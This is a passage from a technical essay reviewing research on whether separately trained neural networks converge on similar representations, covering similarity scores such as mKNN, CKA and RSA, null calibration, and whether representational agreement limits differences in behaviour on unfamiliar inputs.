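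Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, for minimal networks on sufficiently hard tasks, a linear match at the last layer implies one at every earlier layer. This makes precise the idea that harder tasks leave fewer solutions. But large networks usually aren't minimal, because they have spare capacity. The theorem also proves a match only on the task inputs where it assumes one.

### From similar representations to similar behaviour

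*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that similar representations are also functionally similar for every task whose answer is a function of the input. The argument from convergence needs a result in this direction, from representation to function. The paper defines two representations as similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other does, and as functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the correct answer that the other does. For example, if two representations contain the same information about a photograph, they contain the same information about whether it shows a bird.

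The guarantee has two limits. First, it concerns what an ideal readout could extract, and Almudévar and Ortega state that actual readouts need not give the same predictions. Two networks that both store x1 and x2 are functionally similar in this sense even if one outputs x1 and the other outputs x2. Second, the definitions use conditional mutual information, which averages over the data distribution. A network that stores only x1 and one that stores only x2 therefore count as similar if x1 and x2 are always equal in the data.

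This definition also ignores how a network encodes the information, so it counts any two networks that lose none of it as similar, however different their geometry. Almudévar and Ortega therefore prove a second version, which counts only the information that a chosen family of functions, such as linear maps, can extract. They tested it on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models by model stitching, which feeds one network's representation through a small trained adapter into another's readout. As similarity approached its maximum, the stitched network almost always kept at least 95 per cent of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity also worked well. Each comparison used a single dataset, so the tests did not measure behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

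*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) shows that the more similar two kernels are, the lower the limit on the extra error from stitching, provided that small changes in the representation cause only small changes in the readout's output. The error is again an average over one shared distribution of inputs, and stitching trains an adapter that can correct for differences that would remain between the original networks.

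### When function and representation come apart

Almudévar and Ortega's guarantee does not contradict the dissociation that Braun and colleagues found in two-layer linear networks, because it concerns an ideal readout for each task rather than the one that a network actually has. Braun and colleagues also examine what happens if training prefers some perfect fits to others. Their formulas imply the following:

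| What the network minimises among perfect fits | Kernel on the training inputs | Response to input directions absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | Almost arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Error when inputs are noisy | Almost arbitrary | Zero |
| Error when weights are noisy | Fixed | Arbitrary |
| Sum of squared weights | Fixed | Zero |

The two middle rows show that convergence of representations and agreement on unfamiliar inputs can have different causes. Noise in the inputs penalises any response that the task does not need, including responses to unseen directions. Every network that minimises the resulting error computes the same function on all inputs, but its hidden representation can vary almost freely. Noise in the weights forces all the networks to have the same kernel on the training inputs, but their responses to unseen directions can vary freely because the training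 inputs never activate those directions. Researchers who compared only kernels would find perfect convergence in networks that can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and little convergence in networks that always behave alike.

Performance on new data does not determine a network's representation either. Braun and colleagues show that networks can fit one dataset perfectly and do as well as possible on another, even though their hidden representation of the original inputs is almost arbitrary. In their simulations, how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on which preference each satisfied, and much less on whether the two computed the same function. They found that representations could vary in a similar way in a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits.

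The last row is the only case in which everything converges, because minimising the sum of squared weights fixes both the kernel and the function for all inputs, including unfamiliar ones. So a preference among perfect fits can produce the agreement that the argument from convergence depends on, though in the two-feature example the networks would agree on the wrong answer.

### What a bound on unfamiliar inputs would need

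For networks with softmax outputs, some algebra shows exactly what is missing. Let A be the linear map that best relates the two networks' embeddings on familiar inputs, and let B be the inverse of its transpose, which is the corresponding map for unembeddings. Write d₁ for g₁(y) − g₁(y0), and d₂ for the same difference in network 2. On any input x, the log odds of y against y0 differ between the networks by

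(f₁(x) − A f₂(x))·d₁ + A f₂(x)·(d₁ − B d₂).

The left-hand term measures the map's error on the embeddings of x, and the right-hand term measures its error on the readouts. For example, suppose the readouts match perfectly, d₁ has length 10, and the map misses the embedding of x by at most 0.1. The log odds then differ by at most 1, so the odds differ by a factor of at most about 2.7.

Researchers can check the readouts directly, because the unembeddings are the same for every input. But they have no guarantee that a map fitted on familiar inputs will hold on unfamiliar ones. They could measure the fit on some unfamiliar inputs, but they could compare the networks' outputs on those inputs just as easily. To bound how much the outputs differ on untested inputs, they would need a reason why training makes different networks generalise in the same way, as minimising the squared weights does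 in linear networks. None of these theorems gives such a reason for large nonlinear networks.

Limiting how fast each network's embedding can change would bound how much the networks differ near familiar inputs, but the bound would weaken with distance from those inputs. For a language model, the bound would also have to hold at every step of an answer, because one different word changes the input for all the words that follow. To limit how far models can depart from people, we would also need evidence that at least one of the models is humanlike on the same unfamiliar inputs.

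## Similarity scores between networks and what inflates them

The theorems don't establish how similar the representations of real networks are, so researchers measure it. They give two networks the same inputs, record the vectors that each network assigns to them, and compute a single score for how similar the two sets of vectors are. These scores are the main evidence for the first premise of the argument from convergence. But different measures can give conflicting results, and some scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated.

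### Three similarity scores

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) compares which inputs lie close together. For each input i, let N₁(i) be the set of the k inputs whose vectors are nearest to that of i in network 1, and N₂(i) the same for network 2. With n inputs,

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k,

where the vertical bars count the inputs that the two sets share. The score is 1 if every input has the same k neighbours in both networks. It ignores how far away the neighbours are, their order within the set, and the arrangement of everything outside it.

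Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole kernels. In the common linear version, researchers subtract the average vector from all of a network's vectors, compute the kernels K₁ and K₂, and then calculate

CKA = Σᵢⱼ K₁(i, j)·K₂(i, j) / √( Σᵢⱼ K₁(i, j)² · Σᵢⱼ K₂(i, j)² ).

CKA scores run from 0 to 1, with a score of 1 if the kernels are proportional. Rotations and changes of overall scale don't affect the score, but it is sensitive to the unequal stretching that linear identifiability permits. Large kernel entries dominate the sums, so the positions of widely separated groups affect the score far more than the arrangement within each group.

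Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the distances D₁(i, j) and D₂(i, j) between every pair of different inputs. A common version ranks the distances in each network from smallest to largest and correlates the ranks:

RSA = corr( rank D₁(i, j), rank D₂(i, j) ).

This version uses only the order of the distances, not their sizes. It counts all pairs equally, so close neighbours have little influence. With 1,024 inputs, at most 2 per cent of the 523,776 pairs join an input to one of its ten nearest neighbours.

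Two small examples show how far the scores can diverge. Each network stores one number per input. In the first, network 1 places a cat, a dog and a horse at 0, 1 and 3, and a car, a bus and a lorry at 100, 101 and 103. Network 2 swaps the dog with the horse and the bus with the lorry. In the second, network 1 places three pairs of similar inputs at 0 and 1, 100 and 101, and 200 and 201, and network 2 swaps the second pair with the third.

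| Difference between the networks | mKNN (k = 1) | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps within two distant groups | 0 | 0.999 | 0.73 |
| Swap of two whole pairs | 1 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

In the first example, CKA is almost perfect although no input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. In the second, every input keeps its nearest neighbour but CKA is low.

### The measurements behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

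Huh and colleagues used mKNN with k = 10 for their main results. They first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict, because it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. The argument is reasonable, but they chose mKNN after CKA had given a weaker result.

They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a dataset of scenes. They also counted how many of 19 image classification tasks each model solved, defined as reaching at least 80 per cent of the best model's performance. Models that solved many tasks had more similar representations than models that solved few. However, 60 of the 78 were the same type of network (ResNets), trained by contrastive learning on different image collections, many of them synthetic. The networks trained on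 synthetic images are probably among the weaker ones, so the comparison reflects differences in training data as well as in ability.

Huh and colleagues got a more surprising result when they compared vision models with language models. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models. For a photograph of a lighthouse, for example, the score takes the ten captions that the language model places nearest to the lighthouse's caption, and counts how many of their images are also among the photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher when compared with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear.

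Scores were highest for CLIP, a vision model that learns from images and captions together and so is not independent of language. They were lower for versions of CLIP trained further to classify images. More detailed captions raised the scores, as expected if missing information limits the agreement.

The cross-modal scores reached only 0.16, which means that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each input's 10 neighbours. By chance, each neighbour in one model would have a 10/1,023 probability of also being a neighbour in the other, so the expected overlap is about 0.1 neighbours, or a score of about 0.01. If the 1,024 inputs were independent, the chance score would have a standard deviation of about 0.001, so luck cannot explain a score of 0.16.

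The agreement is real, then, but more than eight of the ten neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this gap is mostly noise or reflects major differences. Part of it may be harmless, since an input's tenth neighbour may be barely closer than its twentieth, so a slight change in the representation can swap them. Captions also omit much of what images show, so a perfect score may be impossible. For the same reason, we can't infer much from the 0.16 score about how similar two language models trained on much the same text would be.

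### How width and depth inflate the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One involves width, the number of entries in a representation, and the other involves depth, the number of layers.

Width inflates CKA because CKA includes the kernel entry of each input with itself. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the kernel entries for different inputs are small compared with those for an input and itself. Two unrelated wide representations therefore both have kernels with large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which raises their CKA score. Gröger and colleagues show that chance CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of inputs, as long as d is much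 smaller than n. In the cross-modal comparisons, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula. If r₁ and r₂ are the effective dimensions of the two representations, which measure how many directions the inputs really spread over, the average CKA over all possible random pairings is

√(r₁·r₂) / (n − 1).

Two unrelated representations made of independent random numbers have a CKA of about d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs and d is the number of dimensions. With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.09 at 100 dimensions, 0.5 at 1,024 and 0.8 at 4,096. Real networks' activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, so their chance scores are lower than this formula gives for their width.

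The same inflation occurs when two representations have some real similarity. Gröger and colleagues prove for a simple random model that, if the number of inputs stays fixed, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the true similarity. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with language models, adding random noise to a representation raised its CKA with another, as did shuffling the inputs.

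One remedy is debiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal entries and corrects for their effect on the rest of the calculation. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared one random matrix with others of 10 to 250,000 columns and found that debiased CKA was near zero at every width, as it should be for unrelated data. RSA also stays near zero for unrelated data, because it uses only pairs of different inputs. The chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width.

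Depth can inflate similarity scores because deeper networks have more layers to compare. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. With more comparisons, the highest score tends to be larger by chance. A network with 24 layers and another with 32 give 768 scores. If these were independent and averaged 0.10 for unrelated data, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest would be about 0.13. Adjacent layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with random data arranged as pairs of imaginary networks, whose highest CKA was greater with 128 layers than with 2. Deeper networks also tend to be wider, so the effects of depth and width usually occur together.

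### Calibration against shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what each pair of networks would score by chance. This null calibration works for any similarity score with a known maximum. For images and captions, the procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, using the same shuffle for all layers. Calculate all the scores again and keep the highest.
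3. Repeat the second step several hundred times with different shuffles.
4. Sort the real score and the shuffled scores together, and take the value 95 per cent of the way up the list as the threshold τ.
5. If the real score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is 0.

Shuffling destroys any real correspondence between the networks but leaves each one's width, depth and internal geometry unchanged. The threshold therefore includes the similarity that those properties produce on their own. Taking the highest score across all pairs of layers within each shuffle accounts for depth. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best would let depth inflate the score again.

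Suppose we use only 19 shuffles. Together with the real score this gives 20 values, and the threshold is the 19th from the bottom. If the real score is the highest of all, the threshold is simply the highest shuffled score. Here are some invented results for a small and a large language model, each compared with the same vision model:

| Score and model | Real score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
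|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, small model | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| CKA, large model | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| mKNN, small model | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| mKNN, large model | 0.16 | 0.012 | 0.15 |

The large model looks more similar to the vision model on raw CKA scores, but the increase disappears after calibration. Calibration hardly changes the mKNN scores because their chance level is so low.

### What survives calibration

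Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 12 language models and 17 vision models, giving 204 pairs, with the same 1,024 images and captions that Huh and colleagues had used. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' ability, before and after calibration:

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
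| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend weakened substantially or disappeared in measures that compare the whole arrangement, but remained in those that compare neighbours. Results for video and text were similar, although the mKNN trend appeared only with the larger video models.

These correlations measure whether similarity grows with ability, not whether models are similar at all. After calibration, all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance on both CKA and mKNN. So the calibrated results undermine the claim that overall geometry converges as models improve, but not the claim that different models' geometries are similar to some degree. They also barely weaken Huh and colleagues' main evidence, because it came from mKNN.

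Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on how close neighbours are, using a version of CKA whose kernel depends almost entirely on the distances between very close inputs. After calibration, the scores for most pairs of models were indistinguishable from chance. The models agreed to some extent on which inputs were neighbours, but apparently not on the distances between them.

All the language models in these comparisons date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so the 204 pairs don't show whether neighbour agreement has kept rising since then.

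### The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis

Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues propose that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and different kinds of data, converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships, meaning that the same inputs end up near each other. The hypothesis does not require a shared global geometry. They call it the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations in his *Categories*.

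They describe this as refining the Platonic hypothesis, not refuting it. If two representations have exactly the same geometry, every input has the same neighbours in both, so complete global convergence implies local convergence. Local convergence does not imply global convergence, so the Aristotelian hypothesis is the weaker claim. Their data support it but offer little support for global convergence. They add that there is no known true scale of similarity to check the scores against, so a missing trend is a lack of evidence for global convergence, not evidence against it.

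However, the implication holds only for exact matches. In the example with animals and vehicles, CKA was 0.999 and mKNN was 0, so two networks can have almost perfect global agreement, as measured by CKA, without sharing any nearest neighbours. In practice, neither global nor local agreement guarantees the other.

Shared neighbourhoods on familiar inputs, like matching kernels, are weak evidence that networks will agree on unfamiliar ones. In the two-feature example, the nearest neighbour of (1, −1) is (1, 1) for a network that stores only x1, but (−1, −1) for one that stores only x2. Neighbour agreement would limit differences in behaviour only if the networks also placed new inputs among the same familiar ones.

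### Whether the agreement is only local

Two later papers dispute the conclusion that convergence is only local. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that mKNN and CKA differ in two ways. mKNN is local and depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on the sizes of the similarities. To separate the two differences, they needed a global measure that ignores distances.

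They used the minimum spanning tree, which joins all the inputs into one connected network with the smallest possible total link length. With 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. This score also rose with model size on the same 204 pairs with the same calibration.

You and colleagues then required the shared links to match in length as well. At one setting, a link whose relative length differed by 10 per cent between the models counted as only about 0.39 of a full match. The scores fell to 39 per cent of their original level for neighbours and 35 per cent for trees. Any added requirement would lower the scores somewhat, but stricter ones also weakened the trend with model size. The researchers conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between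 them.

The evidence for the global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the tree score largely measures the same thing as mKNN with k = 1. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models. The trees' other links matched more often than chance, but no trend with model size was established.

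Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration shows that the global trend is spurious. The threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance similarity, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. If a larger model has one layer with a very high effective dimension, the threshold rises for the whole model. The larger model can then get a lower calibrated score than a smaller one, even if its best-matched layers are just as similar to the vision model's.

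They tested this on four families of language models, calculating the rank correlation between model size and CKA within each family:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived in Pythia, where the raw scores rose faster than the threshold. When the researchers compared only middle layers or only last layers, instead of choosing the best pair, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA figures are weak evidence either way because each family had only three sizes, and three models would fall into any given order by chance one time in six.

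Results for debiased CKA add to the uncertainty. Calibration should change this measure little, because width does not inflate it with chance similarity. Shi and colleagues found that its trends within model families moved by at most 0.06, but Gröger and colleagues reported a drop from 0.65 to −0.01 across all their pairs. Correlations within families can differ from those across families, but neither paper explains such a large gap.

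Even whether neighbour agreement rises or falls with model size depends on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues cut off unusually large entries before measuring distances, because a few extreme values can otherwise dominate the result. With this step, and using only middle layers, Shi and colleagues found that mKNN rose with size in the BLOOMZ family, with a rank correlation of 0.84. When they only rescaled the vectors to equal length, the correlation was −0.92, so the larger models shared fewer neighbours with the vision models.

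## How fine-grained the agreement is

Most of the neighbour scores so far come from the same 1,024 images and captions. An input's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1 per cent of that set, and may be only loosely related to the input. Two models could both place a photograph of a car near the few other vehicles but differ in which cars they place closest together. Such differences matter for the argument from convergence because behaviour on an unfamiliar input may depend on them.

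### Images and captions in larger datasets

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 image–caption pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million pairs. They compared DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone, with OpenLLaMA 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. With ten neighbours per query, the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. But when the number of neighbours stayed at 1 per cent of the collection, the score remained fairly stable.

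These results are compatible because the models agree on broad categories but not on how items are arranged within them. The share of the collection that counts as "near" determines which level of detail is compared. Suppose the query is a photograph of a car. A collection of 1,024 images may contain only a handful of other vehicles, so both models place those nearest. A collection of 15 million contains thousands of cars. The vision model's ten nearest neighbours may then be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's are captions that name the same make, so the two lists hardly overlap. If each list is extended to 150,000 neighbours (1 per cent of the collection), both can include most of the cars, in whatever order, and the overlap returns.

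Gröger and colleagues concluded that local agreement survives calibration, but they counted roughly the nearest 1 per cent of items as local. Koepke and colleagues therefore interpret the surviving agreement as coarse overlap. They interpret the rise in agreement with model ability the same way. Among a million pairs, better language models agreed with DINOv2 more than weaker ones did on the top 10,000 neighbours, but not on the top ten.

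A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what would be expected by chance with 15 million pairs, so some finer agreement remains. But it may not mean much, because most of the matches the researchers inspected in the largest collections were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped by a few pixels.

Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the change of scale. They prove that the expected loss of shared neighbours depends on how many inputs one model moves across the boundary between the other's k nearest inputs and the rest. Adding inputs while keeping k fixed draws this boundary closer to the query, so smaller differences between the models can move an input across it. The larger collection measures agreement between the same models at a finer scale, so the lower score does not mean the small-scale score was wrong.

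### Why images and captions disagree on details

Captions leave out much of what images show, which could explain the disagreement. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write captions of different lengths, the longest 1,000 words or more, for photographs from the ImageNet dataset. Longer captions raised the agreement between vision and language models, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement among vision models when measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA).

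The gap arises because a few large directions of variation dominate CKA but not RSA. The RSA between vision and language models was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three largest directions in each model, and 0.55 when they kept all of them. Those three directions held less than a third of each model's variation, so the models differed in much of the rest.

Koepke and colleagues argue that the smaller directions are not noise. The stronger evidence for this is that restoring them lowered the RSA between two vision models by only 0.02 and between two language models by 0.003, so models that learn from the same kind of data do agree on this structure. Koepke and colleagues also point out that each model's partial representation keeps getting closer to its own full one as the smaller directions are restored, but this would happen even if those directions were noise, since the full representation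 includes any noise.

The division into coarse agreement and fine disagreement is also only approximate. Within a single ImageNet class, vision and language models reached 77 to 85 per cent of the vision models' level on RSA, a higher share than for the ordering of all the photographs together, so their disagreement extends beyond the finest details.

Some low scores reflect a flaw in the measure. Images and captions can each have many good matches, but mKNN pairs each image with only one caption. In one test, the researchers used 12 generated images for each text prompt. An image's ten nearest neighbours could then all come from its own prompt, while the prompt's neighbours in the language model had to be other prompts, because the model had only one copy of each. The mKNN score fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as the researchers added images, but CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between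 0.56 and 0.59. An earlier version of the paper treated this fall as evidence of weaker alignment, but the latest version attributes it to mKNN itself.

### Models that learn from the same kind of data

For models that imitate text, comparisons between language models are more relevant than comparisons between language and vision models. The cross-modal results test whether the world alone can make very different learners alike. The argument from convergence depends only on language models resembling each other, and they all learn by predicting the next piece of human writing. Their agreement may come from this shared data and training objective rather than from a common model of reality, but it could still limit how differently they behave.

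Language models agree with one another on much finer distinctions than the earlier tests measured. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from different families captions of photographs in the same ImageNet class, such as a single breed of dog, and compared how the models ranked the distances between the captions. The correlations between the models' rankings were 0.94 to 0.98, and the models agreed at every caption length.

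Larger collections hardly weakened the agreement either. The 3-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA shared 59 to 62 per cent of their single nearest neighbours at every collection size up to a million. Shi and colleagues measured the same effect on collections of 256 to 16,384 photographs and captions. Their pairs included copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, trained from different seeds. Their fitted trends imply the following changes in mKNN, with ten neighbours, each time the collection doubles:

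| Models compared | Typical change per doubling |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M with different seeds | −1% |
| Two different vision models | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | −33% |
| Unrelated representations | −50% |

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) compared 23 language models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It found that the models shared relations within individual concepts as well as between them.

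This is some of the best evidence for the argument's first premise, that separately trained models have similar representations, but it does not show that the representations are the same. Even in the two OpenLLaMA models, which come from one family, the nearest neighbours differed about 40 per cent of the time. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) used a version of RSA that can give more weight to pairs of nearby inputs. The coarse arrangement of texts was very similar across language models, but local neighbourhoods differed substantially. Ordinary RSA scores can hide such differences because close neighbours have little influence on them.

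The agreement also depends on the text. The correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 come from fluent captions that a single model wrote in a uniform style. On the much shorter original Wikipedia captions, a pair of language models from different families reached only 0.75. Koepke and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the captions. Put another way, a short caption leaves more for models to fill in, and they fill it in differently.

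*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* tests unusual inputs more directly. Agreement between language models decreased when the researchers replaced ordinary sentences with lists of words or with "jabberwocky", which keeps a sentence's grammar but uses invented words. This is an extreme case, since few people need a model to handle such text, but it suggests that similarity on ordinary text overstates similarity on text unlike the training data.

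### Whether agreement still grows with ability

Huh and colleagues expected language models to become more similar to vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to the 19 language models from that work, relating benchmark performance to agreement with the vision model DINOv2, and used it to predict the agreement of 36 newer models. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the predictions were less accurate than using the newer models' average agreement for every model, because agreement levelled off while performance kept rising. R² ranged from −0.58 to −1.75, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than that average.

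The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to the task of predicting text, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49. It did not hold on any of the six benchmarks when the researchers replaced mKNN with calibrated CKA or RSA. Further training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, did not explain why the trend broke down, because newer models without it also levelled off.

The levelling off may not come from the language models, though. The test held the vision side fixed and used the short Wikipedia captions, which limit agreement for any language model. The researchers found the same result with four sizes of DINOv2, but not with other kinds of vision model. All the language models had openly available weights, and none is close to the strongest systems of late 2026. The results therefore undermine a simple extrapolation of the old trend, but they do not establish a ceiling. They also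 do not test whether newer language models are becoming more similar to one another.

### Which relations the models share

The pattern that You and colleagues found, in which models agree more on which inputs are related than on distances, also held for video and text, and when they replaced straight-line distances with ones that take account of how the data spread around each point. Shi and colleagues place this finding and rival ones in a common framework. They call one test of agreement stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. For exact agreement, the main tests form a chain, from strongest to weakest:

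1. The distances are the same, apart from overall scale.
2. All the distances have the same order.
3. Each input ranks the other inputs in the same order of closeness.
4. Each input has the same k nearest neighbours.

The mathematical derivation behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts agreement at the top of this chain, but the main evidence for the hypothesis is for agreement at the bottom. Models can agree at the bottom and disagree higher up, so papers using different tests can reach different conclusions about the same models without contradicting one another.

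In the 136 pairs of vision and language models that Shi and colleagues tested, the models differed in which inputs they placed closer together, not just in how far apart they placed them. The test looked for a curve that would turn one model's distances into the other's while preserving their order. The best curve typically explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the discrepancy than a straight line did. This counts against reading You and colleagues' finding as a sign that models order distances the same way and only stretch them differently.

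The framework also covers separately trained models. Shi and colleagues prove, for an idealised case, that two learners with different contrastive objectives come to agree on the order of all distances but not on their sizes. If the squared distance between two inputs is D in one learner, it is 2(1 − exp(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a constant of the training objective. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become about 0.79 and 1.73, so the ratio between them shrinks from 4 to 2.2. In simulations, the learners needed about 17 billion examples to agree on the order of all the distances between eight inputs. The prediction failed in ordinary image networks. After training on 500,000 images, none of the 64 pairs agreed closely enough on which inputs are neighbours to pass the researchers' test.

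In another idealised case, more data led to agreement only with weight decay. The researchers trained linear autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, from different starting weights. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs at any finite data size passed the tests of matching distances or neighbours, because each network kept traces of its starting weights. Weight decay removed those traces, as it does in the two-feature example, and agreement became reliable from about 4,000 examples.

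Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a more concrete account of what models share. They assume that every input has a small set of attributes, such as "animal", "furry" and "small" for a cat, and that a model represents the input roughly as

representation = Σ (strength of attribute × direction of attribute) + noise,

where the sum runs over the attributes that the input has. The list of attributes depends only on the input, so it is the same for all models. The strengths, directions and noise differ from one model to another. If the directions are nearly at right angles and the noise is small, two inputs are close when they have many attributes in common. Strong models would then agree approximately on neighbours but not on exact distances.

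Bangachev and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each representation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. The rewritten representations were often more similar across models than the originals, as the account predicts. But two models with the same list of attributes can behave differently. One may represent "small" more strongly than "furry", and their readouts may use the attributes differently, as when one network returns x1 and another returns x2.

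Bangachev and colleagues' account also implies that models should agree less on rare inputs. A model estimates a representation from examples, and the error of an estimate usually shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the representation of a word that is a hundred times rarer should contain about ten times as much noise. When the researchers compared language models with text-embedding models (which turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search) on common English words, agreement was higher for more frequent words and declined roughly according to this rule. Rare words may differ in other ways too; for instance, models more often split them into several tokens. The researchers expect hardly any alignment on inputs far outside the training distribution, but their word experiment did not include such inputs.

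### Galaxies and simulated worlds

Astronomical measurements provide an external test of whether shared structure reflects the world. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues gave data on galaxies to eleven families of models, without training them further on astronomy. They used linear probes, which make predictions from a weighted sum of a model's activations, to estimate each galaxy's redshift (which indicates distance), stellar mass, and rate of star formation relative to that mass. Larger models gave better estimates. Models with better estimates also agreed more on which galaxies were neighbours, but did not have higher CKA scores. This held even when comparing images of galaxies with their spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength.

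Agreement on neighbours rose with accuracy about physical facts, so this result supports more than similarity between models. It is also encouraging for unfamiliar inputs, since galaxies were probably rare in the general-purpose models' training data. But three numbers describe a galaxy only coarsely. Models could estimate all three well and still disagree about features the probes did not test, such as signs of a recent collision.

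*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict how a simulated environment will change after an action. Each model had a fixed vision network that turned images into vectors and a trainable predictor that used those vectors to forecast the next state. The predictors all had the same architecture, but the vision networks differed. In five environments, including a maze and an object-pushing task, the researchers measured how similar each predictor's neighbours were to those of a reference model.

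Among models with transformer-based vision networks, similarity generally rose over the first ten passes through the data. It usually fell early in training before recovering, so it was not simply carried over from the vision networks. The model with a ResNet, an older kind of vision network, stayed dissimilar. This might be because of its architecture or its poor performance, since it succeeded on 26 per cent of the pushing tasks and the reference model on 90 per cent. Li and colleagues also used small trained adapters to join layers from different predictors, and several combinations planned almost as well as the originals. Models could therefore converge despite different visual inputs, but those that did shared a prediction task, an environment and most of their design.

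### Distinctions that coarse scores miss

In Schröder and colleagues' study, people judged campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners very differently from campaigns to release rightfully convicted ones, although the descriptions differ by only one word. Any reasonable language model would place both descriptions near other sentences about prisons and protests, so two models could have the same coarse neighbours for each description even if only one of them properly represented the difference.

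Suppose typical sentences are about 1 unit apart in both models, but model A places the two descriptions 0.1 apart and model B places them 0.01 apart. If both readouts have length 10 and point along the line between the descriptions, changing the word shifts the log odds of approval by 1 in model A and 0.1 in model B. The odds change by a factor of about 2.7 in A and only 1.1 in B. Training could correct model B's readout only if the data included enough cases where such a difference mattered.

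Averaging makes these differences even harder to detect. In a set of 1,024 sentences, any one sentence appears in only about 0.2 per cent of the pairwise distances. Two models could place that sentence completely differently relative to the others and still have an RSA score close to 1.

Language models agree closely on ordinary text, so large gaps of this kind are less likely there than the image–caption results alone would suggest. But a new moral or legal case may combine familiar words in an unfamiliar way, and the judgment may depend on a single qualification. Large collections of captions contain few such cases, so even very high scores on them don't show how similarly the models would judge one.

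## Swapping, translating and disabling shared representations

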